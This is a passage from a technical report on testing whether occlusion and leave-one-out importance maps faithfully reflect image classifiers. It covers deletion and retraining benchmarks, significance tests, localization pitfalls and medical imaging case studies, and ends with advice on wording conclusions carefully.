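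A deletion test can make a wrong map look faithful if it fills removed regions the same way the map did. In the earlier dog photograph, a curtain scored 0.12 when it was replaced with the average colour and zero when it was replaced with generated content, probably because the classifier reacted to the flat square. A deletion test that also uses the average colour removes the curtain early, the class score drops again, and the map looks faithful. If the test used generated content instead, removing the curtain would not change the class score.

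Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage. They computed Shapley values with four replacements and tested each set with all four. When the test filled regions with the average colour, the values computed with that colour did best, and those computed with inpainting (a simple program that fills a gap from the pixels around it) trailed by 0.044. When the test used inpainting, the order reversed and the average-colour values trailed by 0.070. The values computed with the test's own replacement came first in three of the four tests and were 0.0015 behind first place in the fourth.

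The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between methods. Blücher and colleagues tried 40 set-ups, combining five replacements for the removed segments, four numbers of segments and two networks. They got 17 different rankings of the same methods when they removed the most relevant segments first, and 23 when they removed the least relevant first. In the tests that removed the most relevant segments first, Integrated Gradients beat both LRP and plain gradients when content from other photographs filled the gaps, but came last of the three when a diffusion model filled them. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also reports that tests based on changing pixels give conflicting rankings.

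Part of the disagreement comes from the random control. If $R$ is the area under the random curve, the area for a perfect map can be at most $R$ lower when the most relevant regions are removed first, and at most $1 - R$ higher when the least relevant are removed first. A harsh replacement destroys the prediction after a few random removals, so $R$ is small and most-relevant-first removal can hardly separate a good map from a bad one. A gentle replacement makes $R$ large, so least-relevant-first removal can hardly separate them. Subtracting the most-relevant-first area from the least-relevant-first area gives a score of at most 1 whatever $R$ is. With this score, the 40 set-ups produced only 7 rankings, which differed mainly in how they ordered the weaker methods.

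A sensible test of a leave-one-out map removes segments in both orders, most important first and least important first, and compares the results with at least ten random orders. It uses a replacement that the map did not use. With 50 segments, this takes about 600 runs. It also helps to choose the replacement before looking at the curves, since someone who tries 40 set-ups can probably find one that favours the map.

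### Occlusion compared with other methods

Petsiuk and colleagues compared ordinary occlusion with three other methods on ImageNet. Their own method, RISE, repeatedly covers random parts of the picture and gives each pixel the average class score of the versions in which it stayed visible. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion.

| Method | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
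|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

Occlusion came last in every column, though it trailed Grad-CAM only by small margins. The comparison used a single patch size, 64 pixels wide, which covers 8% of the picture and blurs the map considerably. With a step of 8, occlusion needed 441 runs, while RISE used 8,000 for the ResNet-50. RISE also darkens pixels to zero, the same replacement value the deletion test uses. The table therefore tests only one version of occlusion, though none of this shows that a smaller patch would have won.

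In a fairer comparison, Blücher and colleagues gave leave-one-out and the Shapley value the same 25 segments and scored both methods by the difference between the two deletion areas. Their leave-one-out score is the drop in log probability.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Shapley value, inpainting | 0.47 |
| Shapley value, average colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Leave-one-out, inpainting | 0.33 |
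| Gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 |
| Plain gradients | 0.25 |
| Keeping one segment alone, inpainting | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out did clearly better than the simplest gradient methods and about as well as LRP, which needs only one backward pass. The test filled segments by inpainting, which favored leave-one-out because it used the same replacement. LRP removes nothing, so it could not benefit this way. The Shapley value lost 0.07 when its replacement did not match the test's. If leave-one-out lost as much, it would fall to about 0.26, level with plain gradients. The Shapley value's lead is larger than this effect. One would expect a lead because the test removes many regions together, and the Shapley value averages over such removals while leave-one-out uses none of them.

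A fast early drop in the class score isn't always a good sign. In a comparison on two networks, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that Integrated Gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. The review relates this to adversarial examples, in which changing a few pixels can fool the network without removing much of the evidence. Occlusion and LRP did not have this problem. The shape of the whole curve therefore matters as well as its area.

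### Removing regions and retraining

Every test so far gives the classifier pictures unlike those it trained on, so missingness bias affects the result. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, respond by training new networks on the damaged pictures. In their test, which they call ROAR (remove and retrain), the user does the following:

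1. Make an importance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a network from scratch on each copy, five times over, and measure its accuracy on test images damaged in the same way.
4. Compare the results with those for a random ranking. A good map should make accuracy fall faster.

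After Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, a retrained ResNet-50 still classified 63.53% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.68% on clean images. Without retraining, accuracy on the damaged images was 0.5%. Most of the drop in an ordinary deletion test at that level therefore comes from the images differing from those the model was trained on, since most of the information needed for the task is still there. Leave-one-out hides far less at a time, so this result is weak evidence about removing a single patch, but it applies to the later part of a deletion curve, where most of the image is gone.

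In this test, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method did no better than random rankings on three datasets. Two methods that compute gradients on many noisy copies of the picture, then average their squares or take their variance, did much better. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion. Making a 784-patch occlusion map for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images would take about a billion runs before the first of the 25 networks could begin training.

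The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. This happened when Li and colleagues removed the dominant 31st position of their word vectors and the 26th became dominant instead. ROAR would measure only a small drop in accuracy and penalize a map that had correctly marked the 31st position. Hooker and colleagues recognize this limit, and they measure accuracy after removing different amounts of the input, so that a sharp drop can show when the last of a group of redundant inputs has been removed.

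Their own demonstration on artificial data shows the difference even more clearly. They generated 16 features from a random number $z$, and the label records whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four features carry information about it:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

Here $a$ is zero outside the first four positions, $\eta$ is noise that all the features share, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each. Hooker and colleagues ranked the 12 uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, and they take this as proof that retraining is needed. But a linear model fitted to all 16 features will normally give the 12 some weight, because subtracting them cancels the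 shared noise. The trained model therefore depends on them, and the quick fall in accuracy reflected that. Retraining showed only that another model could be accurate without them.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, add that comparisons between maps are unfair because each map has its own retrained network, and that the outline of the removed pixels can reveal the class. If a good map removes exactly the pixels of a heron, the new network can learn the heron shape of the grey gap. Accuracy then stays high, so the good map scores poorly.

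Their alternative changes the original network as little as possible. They divide each image into 16 squares and continue training the network with one random square blanked in half of the images. The position of the blank square is independent of the picture, so it can't reveal the class, and the same adjusted network can test every map. For a ResNet-50, this training took about seven hours. Accuracy on intact images barely changed, from 76.1% to 76.9%, while accuracy with the most damaging square blanked rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. After this training, the choice of replacement hardly affected how the methods ranked. The rankings with random and blurred squares had correlations of at least 0.96 with the ranking for blank squares.

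The test then blanks each square in turn, records the drop in the logit, and measures how well a map's ranking of the squares agrees with the ranking of the drops. These drops are leave-one-out scores for the adjusted network, and the benchmark uses them as the ground truth, so a leave-one-out map with the same squares would score a perfect 1. The best of the other general-purpose methods, a version of Integrated Gradients, reached only 0.25. Such maps therefore predict the effect of a single removal poorly, but this isn't evidence that leave-one-out handles joint effects well. A map that correctly gave credit to two redundant dogs would be penalized. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches almost separately, reached 0.80. Regions interact little in such a network, so different ways of assigning credit should nearly agree.

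### Regions with a known answer

A more direct check is to build a case where the decisive region is known in advance. The backdoor benchmark described earlier does this by training networks to switch class when a planted pattern appears. A user can do something similar on a small scale by stamping a mark on training pictures from many classes and giving them all the same label. Before testing a map, the user should confirm that the network learned the rule by adding the mark to new pictures and then removing it. A faithful leave-one-out map should then peak on the mark.

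*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, tests importance maps on grids of pictures. In its GridPG test, four pictures of different classes form one large image, and the score is the share of the map's importance that falls on the picture of the chosen class. A perfect map scores 1, and an evenly spread one scores 0.25. However, an ordinary network takes the whole grid as input and might use a neighbouring picture. DiFull prevents this by connecting each class output to only one cell. DiPart is in between, because each output also receives input from a small part of the adjacent cells.

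Gradient methods did almost perfectly on DiFull, since a gradient is exactly zero wherever there is no connection, but poorly on GridPG when applied to the input pixels. Passing DiFull is therefore only a minimum requirement. Occlusion located the right cell better on GridPG when Rao, Böhle and Schiele applied it to later layers instead of the pixels. It can lose points on DiFull because a patch across the border between two cells covers part of the relevant picture, and averaging then spreads the patch's score to pixels with no influence. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extends the tests to seven networks and finds very similar results for DiFull and DiPart.

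*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces an artificial dataset with 50,000 training images of 50 cartoon-like bird species. Each species has a different combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A computer renders the birds, so it can draw one without its beak and leave no grey patch. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so such pictures are familiar to the network. For these, the correct answer assigns equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

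The dataset allows two kinds of test. The first checks whether the parts a map marks are enough to identify the species. The second compares a map's ranking of the parts with the drop in the logit when each part is removed. Among the general-purpose methods tested, Integrated Gradients did best on average over three networks. LIME was about as good at finding the important parts, but its scores gave little indication of which mattered more. All the methods ranked the parts poorly. Occlusion was not in the comparison, and the ranking test would not have been an independent check on it, because that test also uses leave-one-out.

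The ranking test also has a problem with redundancy. The designers drew 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, and each combination has only 21 neighbours that differ from it in a single part. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of the species have no such neighbour in the dataset. For those birds, any four of the five parts are enough to identify the species, so an ideal network would stay completely certain after losing any one part, and its leave-one-out scores in probability would all be zero. In real networks, removing a part still changes the logit, and the test ranks the parts by these changes even though they need not affect the answer.

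Tests with known answers also rely on networks built or trained to have those answers, and a method that works on these networks may fail on others. A model can treat altered inputs differently from ordinary ones, so a clean map doesn't prove that the model behaves properly on ordinary inputs.

### Significance tests for a region

A map with hundreds of regions will contain some high scores by chance, especially if the replacement content is random. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) tests whether each region's score is higher than chance would explain. The null hypothesis is roughly that the region's real content raises the class score no more than plausible uninformative content would.

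To test it, the user fills the region $K$ times with content drawn from a generator and counts how often the class score is at least as high as the original $t$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde{t}_k \ge t\}}{K + 1}$$

If two of 99 draws reach the original score, $p$ is 3/100, or 0.03. One region with $p = 0.03$ would be fairly convincing, but among 256 irrelevant regions about eight would reach this level by chance. Burns and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the regions reported as important. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $N$ values of $p$ from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

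$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\alpha}{N}$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate the user accepts. It reports that region and all those before it. With five regions and $\alpha = 0.10$, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the values of $p$ are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70, the first three regions pass.

The cost grows quickly. If 10 of 256 squares matter and $\alpha$ is 0.10, their values of $p$ have to be as low as 1/256, which takes at least 255 draws per square, or 65,280 runs in all. Burns and colleagues' faster version, the One-Shot Feature Test, fills each region only once. If the null hypothesis holds for a region, a rise in the class score is as likely as an equal drop, so the number of large rises estimates how many of the large drops are accidents. The test picks the smallest threshold $z^*$ at which

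$$\frac{1 + \#\{\text{rises of at least } z^*\}}{\#\{\text{drops of at least } z^*\}} \le \alpha$$

With 20 large drops and 3 large rises, the ratio is 4/20, which just passes at $\alpha = 0.2$. At that rate the test can't report fewer than five regions, so it works best on many images together.

In simulations, both tests usually found more of the truly important features than LIME and SHAP did at the same false discovery rate. The simulations suit these tests because they define importance by replacing one feature at a time, as the tests do. On real photographs, Burns and colleagues drew 222 boxes by hand on 50 images and tested them with $\alpha = 0.2$. The fast test selected 72 boxes, of which about 14 would be false if the control worked as intended. Because boxes in one photograph aren't independent, the mathematical guarantee only limits the rate to $\alpha$ times the largest number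 of boxes in any image. With an average of 4.4 boxes, at least one image must have five or more, so the limit is at least 100% and any rate would satisfy it. The evidence that the control works comes from the simulations, where the rate exceeded the target of 0.2 only once, at 0.212.

A significance test also does not correct a bad replacement. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered its probability from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing an arbitrary piece of sky lowered it to 0.811, and the test selected the sky too, because the generator had painted something unrealistic there. Shifting the boxes by one pixel in each direction also changed the selection. On average, two selections shared 75% of their combined boxes.

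Another of their photographs contains two impalas. Replacing the right one sharply lowered the probability of "impala" and replacing the left one barely changed it, but LIME had marked only the left one. Burns and colleagues suggest that LIME marked something the network doesn't use. But as with the two dogs, the removals show only that the left impala was unnecessary while the right one was visible. Replacing both would have helped to settle whether the network uses the left one.

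$p$ can be low even when the effect is small. If the original picture scores 0.0001 higher than each of 999 filled versions, $p$ is 0.001, so a report should give the leave-one-out score beside the test result.

### Fitting the object

Petsiuk and colleagues explain why checking whether a map covers the object cannot establish that the map is faithful to the network. Researchers measure this coverage with the pointing game, which counts how often the map's highest point lies inside an outline drawn by a person. If a network recognizes a car partly by the road, a correct map marks the road, and the pointing game penalizes it.

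Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, use brain scans to show that explanations can localize tumours better without becoming more faithful to the model. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of tumour in 3,064 images from 233 patients. They trained a second version with an added objective that rewards the network when cropping or mirroring an image changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Neither version used the tumour outlines in training.

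| Measure | Ordinary training | Additional objective |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of importance inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole segments (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps fitted the tumours clearly better, but the faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Insertion improved, deletion got worse and the segment-removal test showed no difference. The changes of 0.05 are smaller than the variation of 0.06 to 0.07 between groups of patients, so they aren't firm evidence of a change in either direction. The comparison is also between two networks, each with its own map, and it did not include occlusion. It does show that a map can fit the tumour better without being more faithful.

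Both networks classified more than 94% of the pituitary tumour scans correctly, yet the highest point of the map lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13%. The maps may be wrong, or the networks may be using something other than the tumour. Earlier work on this dataset found that tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. If the networks rely on those parts, a map that highlighted the tumour would look right to a radiologist but misrepresent what the networks used.

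Localization is even harder to interpret when the class has no clear outline. A forest, for example, can fill the whole image, so that every point of the map falls inside it. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten measures, including ones for faithfulness and localization, on occlusion and four other explanation methods applied to classifiers of satellite and aerial images. They caution that methods and measures designed for ordinary photographs may not suit these images.

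## What a score says about the classifier

If a map has passed these tests and the wheel of a car has a high score, the user knows that the classifier's output for this photograph depends on the pixels there. But removing the wheel removed its round outline, tyre tread and black colour all at once, so the score can't show which of them the classifier was using.

### Changing one property at a time

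To find out, the user can edit the wheel instead of removing it. Converting it to greyscale removes the colour and keeps the outline. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, removes much of the texture. Cutting the wheel into small squares and shuffling them breaks up the shape but keeps the colours and most of the texture. The user scores each edit the same way as a removal. Suppose the log-odds of "car" drop as follows, with a patch of road as a control.

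| Edit | Wheel | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the region | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Remove its colour | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Smooth its texture | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shuffle its pieces | 2.6 | 0.2 |

From these numbers, the classifier seems to depend mainly on the wheel's shape. The control matters because shuffling creates seams, and a classifier may react to them as it does to the edges of a grey square. The drops don't have to add up to 3.0, since properties can interact just as regions do.

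Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made such edits to 800 whole photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, it kept only 28%. People who saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second kept 76%, and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62%.

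These results challenge an influential claim by Robert Geirhos and colleagues that such networks favour texture. That claim came from tests on hybrid pictures, such as the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture also filled the background of the hybrids, which gave it an advantage. They add that a network's answer may follow the more prominent of two conflicting cues even if the network doesn't depend on that cue in ordinary pictures. By their own measures, their smoothing left about half of the texture in place, so the 80% probably understates how much the network needs texture.

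The features a network depends on also vary by field. In their tests, networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture.

### From one photograph to a habit

If a patch of grass scores high for "cow" in one photograph, the grass mattered in that photograph, but it may add nothing in another where the cow fills the frame. Showing that the classifier relies on grass requires many photographs, chosen before anyone has looked at their maps, and the same definition of the region in each. It also requires the spread of the scores as well as their average, because an average drop of 0.8 can mean a drop of 0.8 in every photograph, or a drop of 4 in one out of five and no drop in the other four.

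Averaging whole maps makes sense only if each position shows the same part of the subject in every picture. Christopher, Belghith and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of Deep Learning Architectures and Transfer Learning*, met this condition by cropping photographs of the back of the eye around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and using the right-eye orientation throughout. They averaged the occlusion maps of all the test images, separately for healthy eyes and eyes with glaucoma. The lower rim of the disc mattered most in both groups, followed by the upper rim, which matches the order in which glaucoma often damages them. The average doesn't show whether the network used both rims in any single eye. It also can't show whether the network would rely on the outer retina, because the cropping removed it.

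When objects appear in different positions across images, their maps need some other alignment. For microscope images of small DNA rings, *Mapping the Conformational Landscape of DNA Minicircles Through Atomic Force Microscopy* describes centring each map on its own highest values before averaging up to 30 maps per class. Aligning maps by their peaks can produce a bright centre in the average even if the peaks are noise. Aligning them by the object's outline avoids this problem.

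A statistical test can replace the averaged picture. In *Brain Biomarker Interpretation in ASD Using Deep Learning and fMRI*, Li, Dvornek and colleagues (2018) studied a network that uses brain scans to distinguish children with autism from other children. They replaced each of 116 brain regions with the same region from other scans and tested whether the predictions for a whole group shifted, while controlling the false discovery rate. This showed which regions matter for recognizing autism, for recognizing controls, or for both. The scans came from 130 children, only about ten of them in the test set, and each child supplied 144 overlapping samples. A test that treats such samples as independent exaggerates the evidence, so the number of people is the safer sample size.

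A user can check whether a classifier relies on the background by removing either the object or everything else from every test image. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did both in *Mask of truth*, using 93,203 chest X-rays and five conditions. For every condition, networks trained on full X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. The researchers also trained networks on X-rays with a whole rectangle around the lungs removed. These networks still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74, while a model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60.

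Some of this information may be medically legitimate. The heart lies partly outside the lung masks, and the fluid around the lungs that defines one of the conditions may as well. The test also shows only that the surroundings are enough for a moderately accurate diagnosis, not that the networks need them when the lungs are visible. The same procedure gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma. Networks trained and tested on the optic disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 when the disc was removed and 0.44 when a rectangle around it was removed.

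### A skin-lesion classifier

In the skin-lesion study cited earlier for its use of the weight of evidence, Li and colleagues investigated whether a network and dermatologists use similar criteria. They used 10,015 close-up images of seven kinds of lesion, including 6,705 ordinary moles (nevi) and 1,113 melanomas. They trained two networks on 70% of the images, combined the networks' features in a third model, and kept 20% of the images for testing. The combined model was right on 85% of the 2,005 test images, compared with 67% for answering "nevus" every time. It found about 120 of the 223 melanomas in the test set, a recall of 0.54.

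To make the maps, they resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels, slid a square window over it, and filled the window with content sampled to fit the surrounding pixels, as Zintgraf and colleagues had done. They tried windows 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels wide and chose 15 because it captured most of the distinguishing features and gave interpretable results. They then displayed the maps of two random images from each class, 14 in all, and asked two dermatologists from different institutions for their opinions.

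In the melanoma images, the positive regions were dark, dense and asymmetric. The dermatologists recognized blue-white veils and uniform dark brown areas, both clinical signs of melanoma. In the nevi, the map marked the regular pigment network and the lesion's boundary. The researchers thought the marked boundary might mean that the classifier was using the lesion's size. For some classes, the surrounding skin also counted as evidence.

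The maps show that, in these images, the classifier's output depended on places where dermatologists also find diagnostic signs, but not that it used those signs as a dermatologist would. The researchers did not separately vary the colour, texture and outline of a sign such as a blue-white veil. The study also does not report asking the dermatologists to judge random maps or maps from another classifier for comparison. Since the lesion fills much of a typical image, even a poor map could highlight something an expert can name.

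Li and colleagues call the marked features biomarkers and suggest that they could guide diagnosis. The maps describe only the classifier, so they don't show that these features are biomarkers, which have to provide information about patients. The tool's safety depends on results such as the 103 missed melanomas. Maps of those cases might help explain the errors, but two examples per class are not enough.

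Sravani and Koppu (2026), in *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation*, also infer clinical relevance from location, using the same images. They rate each map by its average value inside the lesion minus its average value outside, and take the results as evidence that the predictions are "grounded in clinically relevant lesion regions rather than background artefacts". A positive difference shows only that the map is brighter on average inside the lesion. The network could still be responding there to the colour balance of one clinic's camera. Sravani and Koppu also rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before rating it, which hides how large the effects were.

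### An Alzheimer's classifier in a second country

A sensible map on one hospital's scans doesn't guarantee that the classifier will work well on another's. In *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations*, Massaroli, Chaves and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from scans that show how much sugar the brain consumes. One network had an AUC of 0.96 on the mostly North American data it was developed on, but 0.73 (100 scans) and 0.82 (594 scans) on two groups of patients from Buenos Aires.

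Occlusion maps for Alzheimer's scans in the original data generally marked regions where the disease is known to reduce sugar consumption, so they gave no sign that the network's AUCs would be lower on scans from Buenos Aires. The maps for Buenos Aires were more diffuse. Massaroli and colleagues think this may reflect differences in brain structure or image intensity between the groups, but they show only a few sample maps. Patients were also diagnosed differently, by clinical judgement in the original data and by biological markers or scans in Buenos Aires, which may explain part of the drop in AUC.

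One cause was brightness, a property of the whole image. When the researchers adjusted brightness using the whole dataset's average instead of each scan's own, the AUC was still 0.95 on the original data but only 0.68 on the larger Argentine group. A map of regions is poorly suited to finding a dependence on brightness, because brightness has no particular location. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking that the marked regions stay the same across institutions, scanners and staining methods. Even if they do, the classifier's accuracy on the new patients needs a separate test.

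### What happens between the region and the output

A leave-one-out score compares two outputs, so it contains no information about the steps that produced them. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use the score as the starting point for studying those steps. They remove a visual cue, such as the background, and keep only the cases in which the logit of the predicted class drops by more than a threshold. They then run the network on the pictures with and without the cue and store the internal states at every layer.

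At each layer $l$, they take the run on the original picture and replace only the states at the cue's location with those from the run without the cue. The rest of the network then continues from this mixture and produces a new logit, $z_c^{(l)}$. The withdrawability at that layer is the share of the original drop that the replacement reproduces:

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

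Here $x^{\setminus q}$ is the picture without the cue $q$, so the denominator is an ordinary leave-one-out score. Suppose the logit is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If replacing the states at an early layer lowers the logit to 5.6, the withdrawability is (8 − 5.6)/(8 − 5), or 0.8. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it to 7.7, the withdrawability is 0.1.

The second measure, locality, is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's own location:

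$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u \in M_l} \lVert h_l^+(u) - h_l^-(u) \rVert}{\sum_{u} \lVert h_l^+(u) - h_l^-(u) \rVert}$$

where $h_l^+(u)$ and $h_l^-(u)$ are the states at position $u$ with and without the cue, and $M_l$ is the set of positions that the cue covers. Wang and Lu call it lock-in when withdrawability falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers.

The tests used two datasets with built-in shortcuts. Waterbirds places birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird, and UrbanCars combines cars with a background and a second object. The table gives the share of cases in which locality fell before withdrawability, the share with stable lock-in, and the median depth of lock-in, where 1 is the end of the network.

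| Dataset and network | Locality fell first | Stable lock-in | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, vision transformer | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

In most cases, the cue's effect spread to other positions before its original location stopped controlling the output, a little after the middle of the network. Two classifiers with the same leave-one-out score could differ in when this happens.

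The paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", can mislead, because removing the cue from the picture does change the output. Wang and Lu selected only cases where it does. The cue's effect persists only when they replace its states partway through a run that began with the cue in the picture. These networks also mix information from different positions, so some loss of control is built into their design. The depth of lock-in is still useful to know, because the best layer for correcting a prediction came before it in 83 to 91% of cases. The best correction before lock-in also raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures by 6 to 9 percentage points more than the best one after it.

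### Wording a conclusion

Published conclusions often go further than the experiment supports. *Deep learning-based prediction of cerebral white matter hyperintensity burden* reports that covering the carotid arteries in neck scans lowered the predicted probability of damage in the brain, and concludes that the maps "prove that both models attend to carotid vascular structures". "Prove" is too strong because the models may have reacted to whatever was used to cover the arteries. "Attend" describes an internal process, which covering part of a scan does not test.

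*Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?* (2026) uses more careful wording. It describes removing the features of one eye-scan slice at a time from glaucoma classifiers, and warns that a response to removal does not show that a region is clinically causal. The researchers no longer had the numbers behind their old heat maps, so they also draw no conclusions from the maps about anatomical landmarks.

A safe sentence about a score includes what the user changed, what the classifier did and how many inputs the user tested. The sentences below use examples from this report, except for the figures on backgrounds, which are invented.

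| Tempting conclusion | Sentence that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The network recognizes Dobermans by this part of the picture. | "Blacking out the top-centre cell lowered the probability of 'Doberman' from 0.95 to 0.67 in this photograph." |
| The network ignores the floor. | "We found no clear effect of the floor with any of three replacements." |
| The network knows what a wheel is. | "Shuffling the pieces of this wheel lowered the log-odds of 'car' by 2.6, and removing its colour lowered them by 0.1." |
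| The network relies on backgrounds. | "In 200 randomly chosen test photographs, replacing the background lowered the log-odds of the correct class by 0.8 on average, and by more than 1 in 60 of them." |
| The network diagnoses melanoma as a dermatologist does. | "In two melanoma images, the regions that raised the score included structures that two dermatologists recognized as signs of melanoma. We did not test which properties of those structures the network used." |
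| The network can't let go of the background. | "In most Waterbirds cases, replacing the background's internal states reversed little of its effect in the later layers." |
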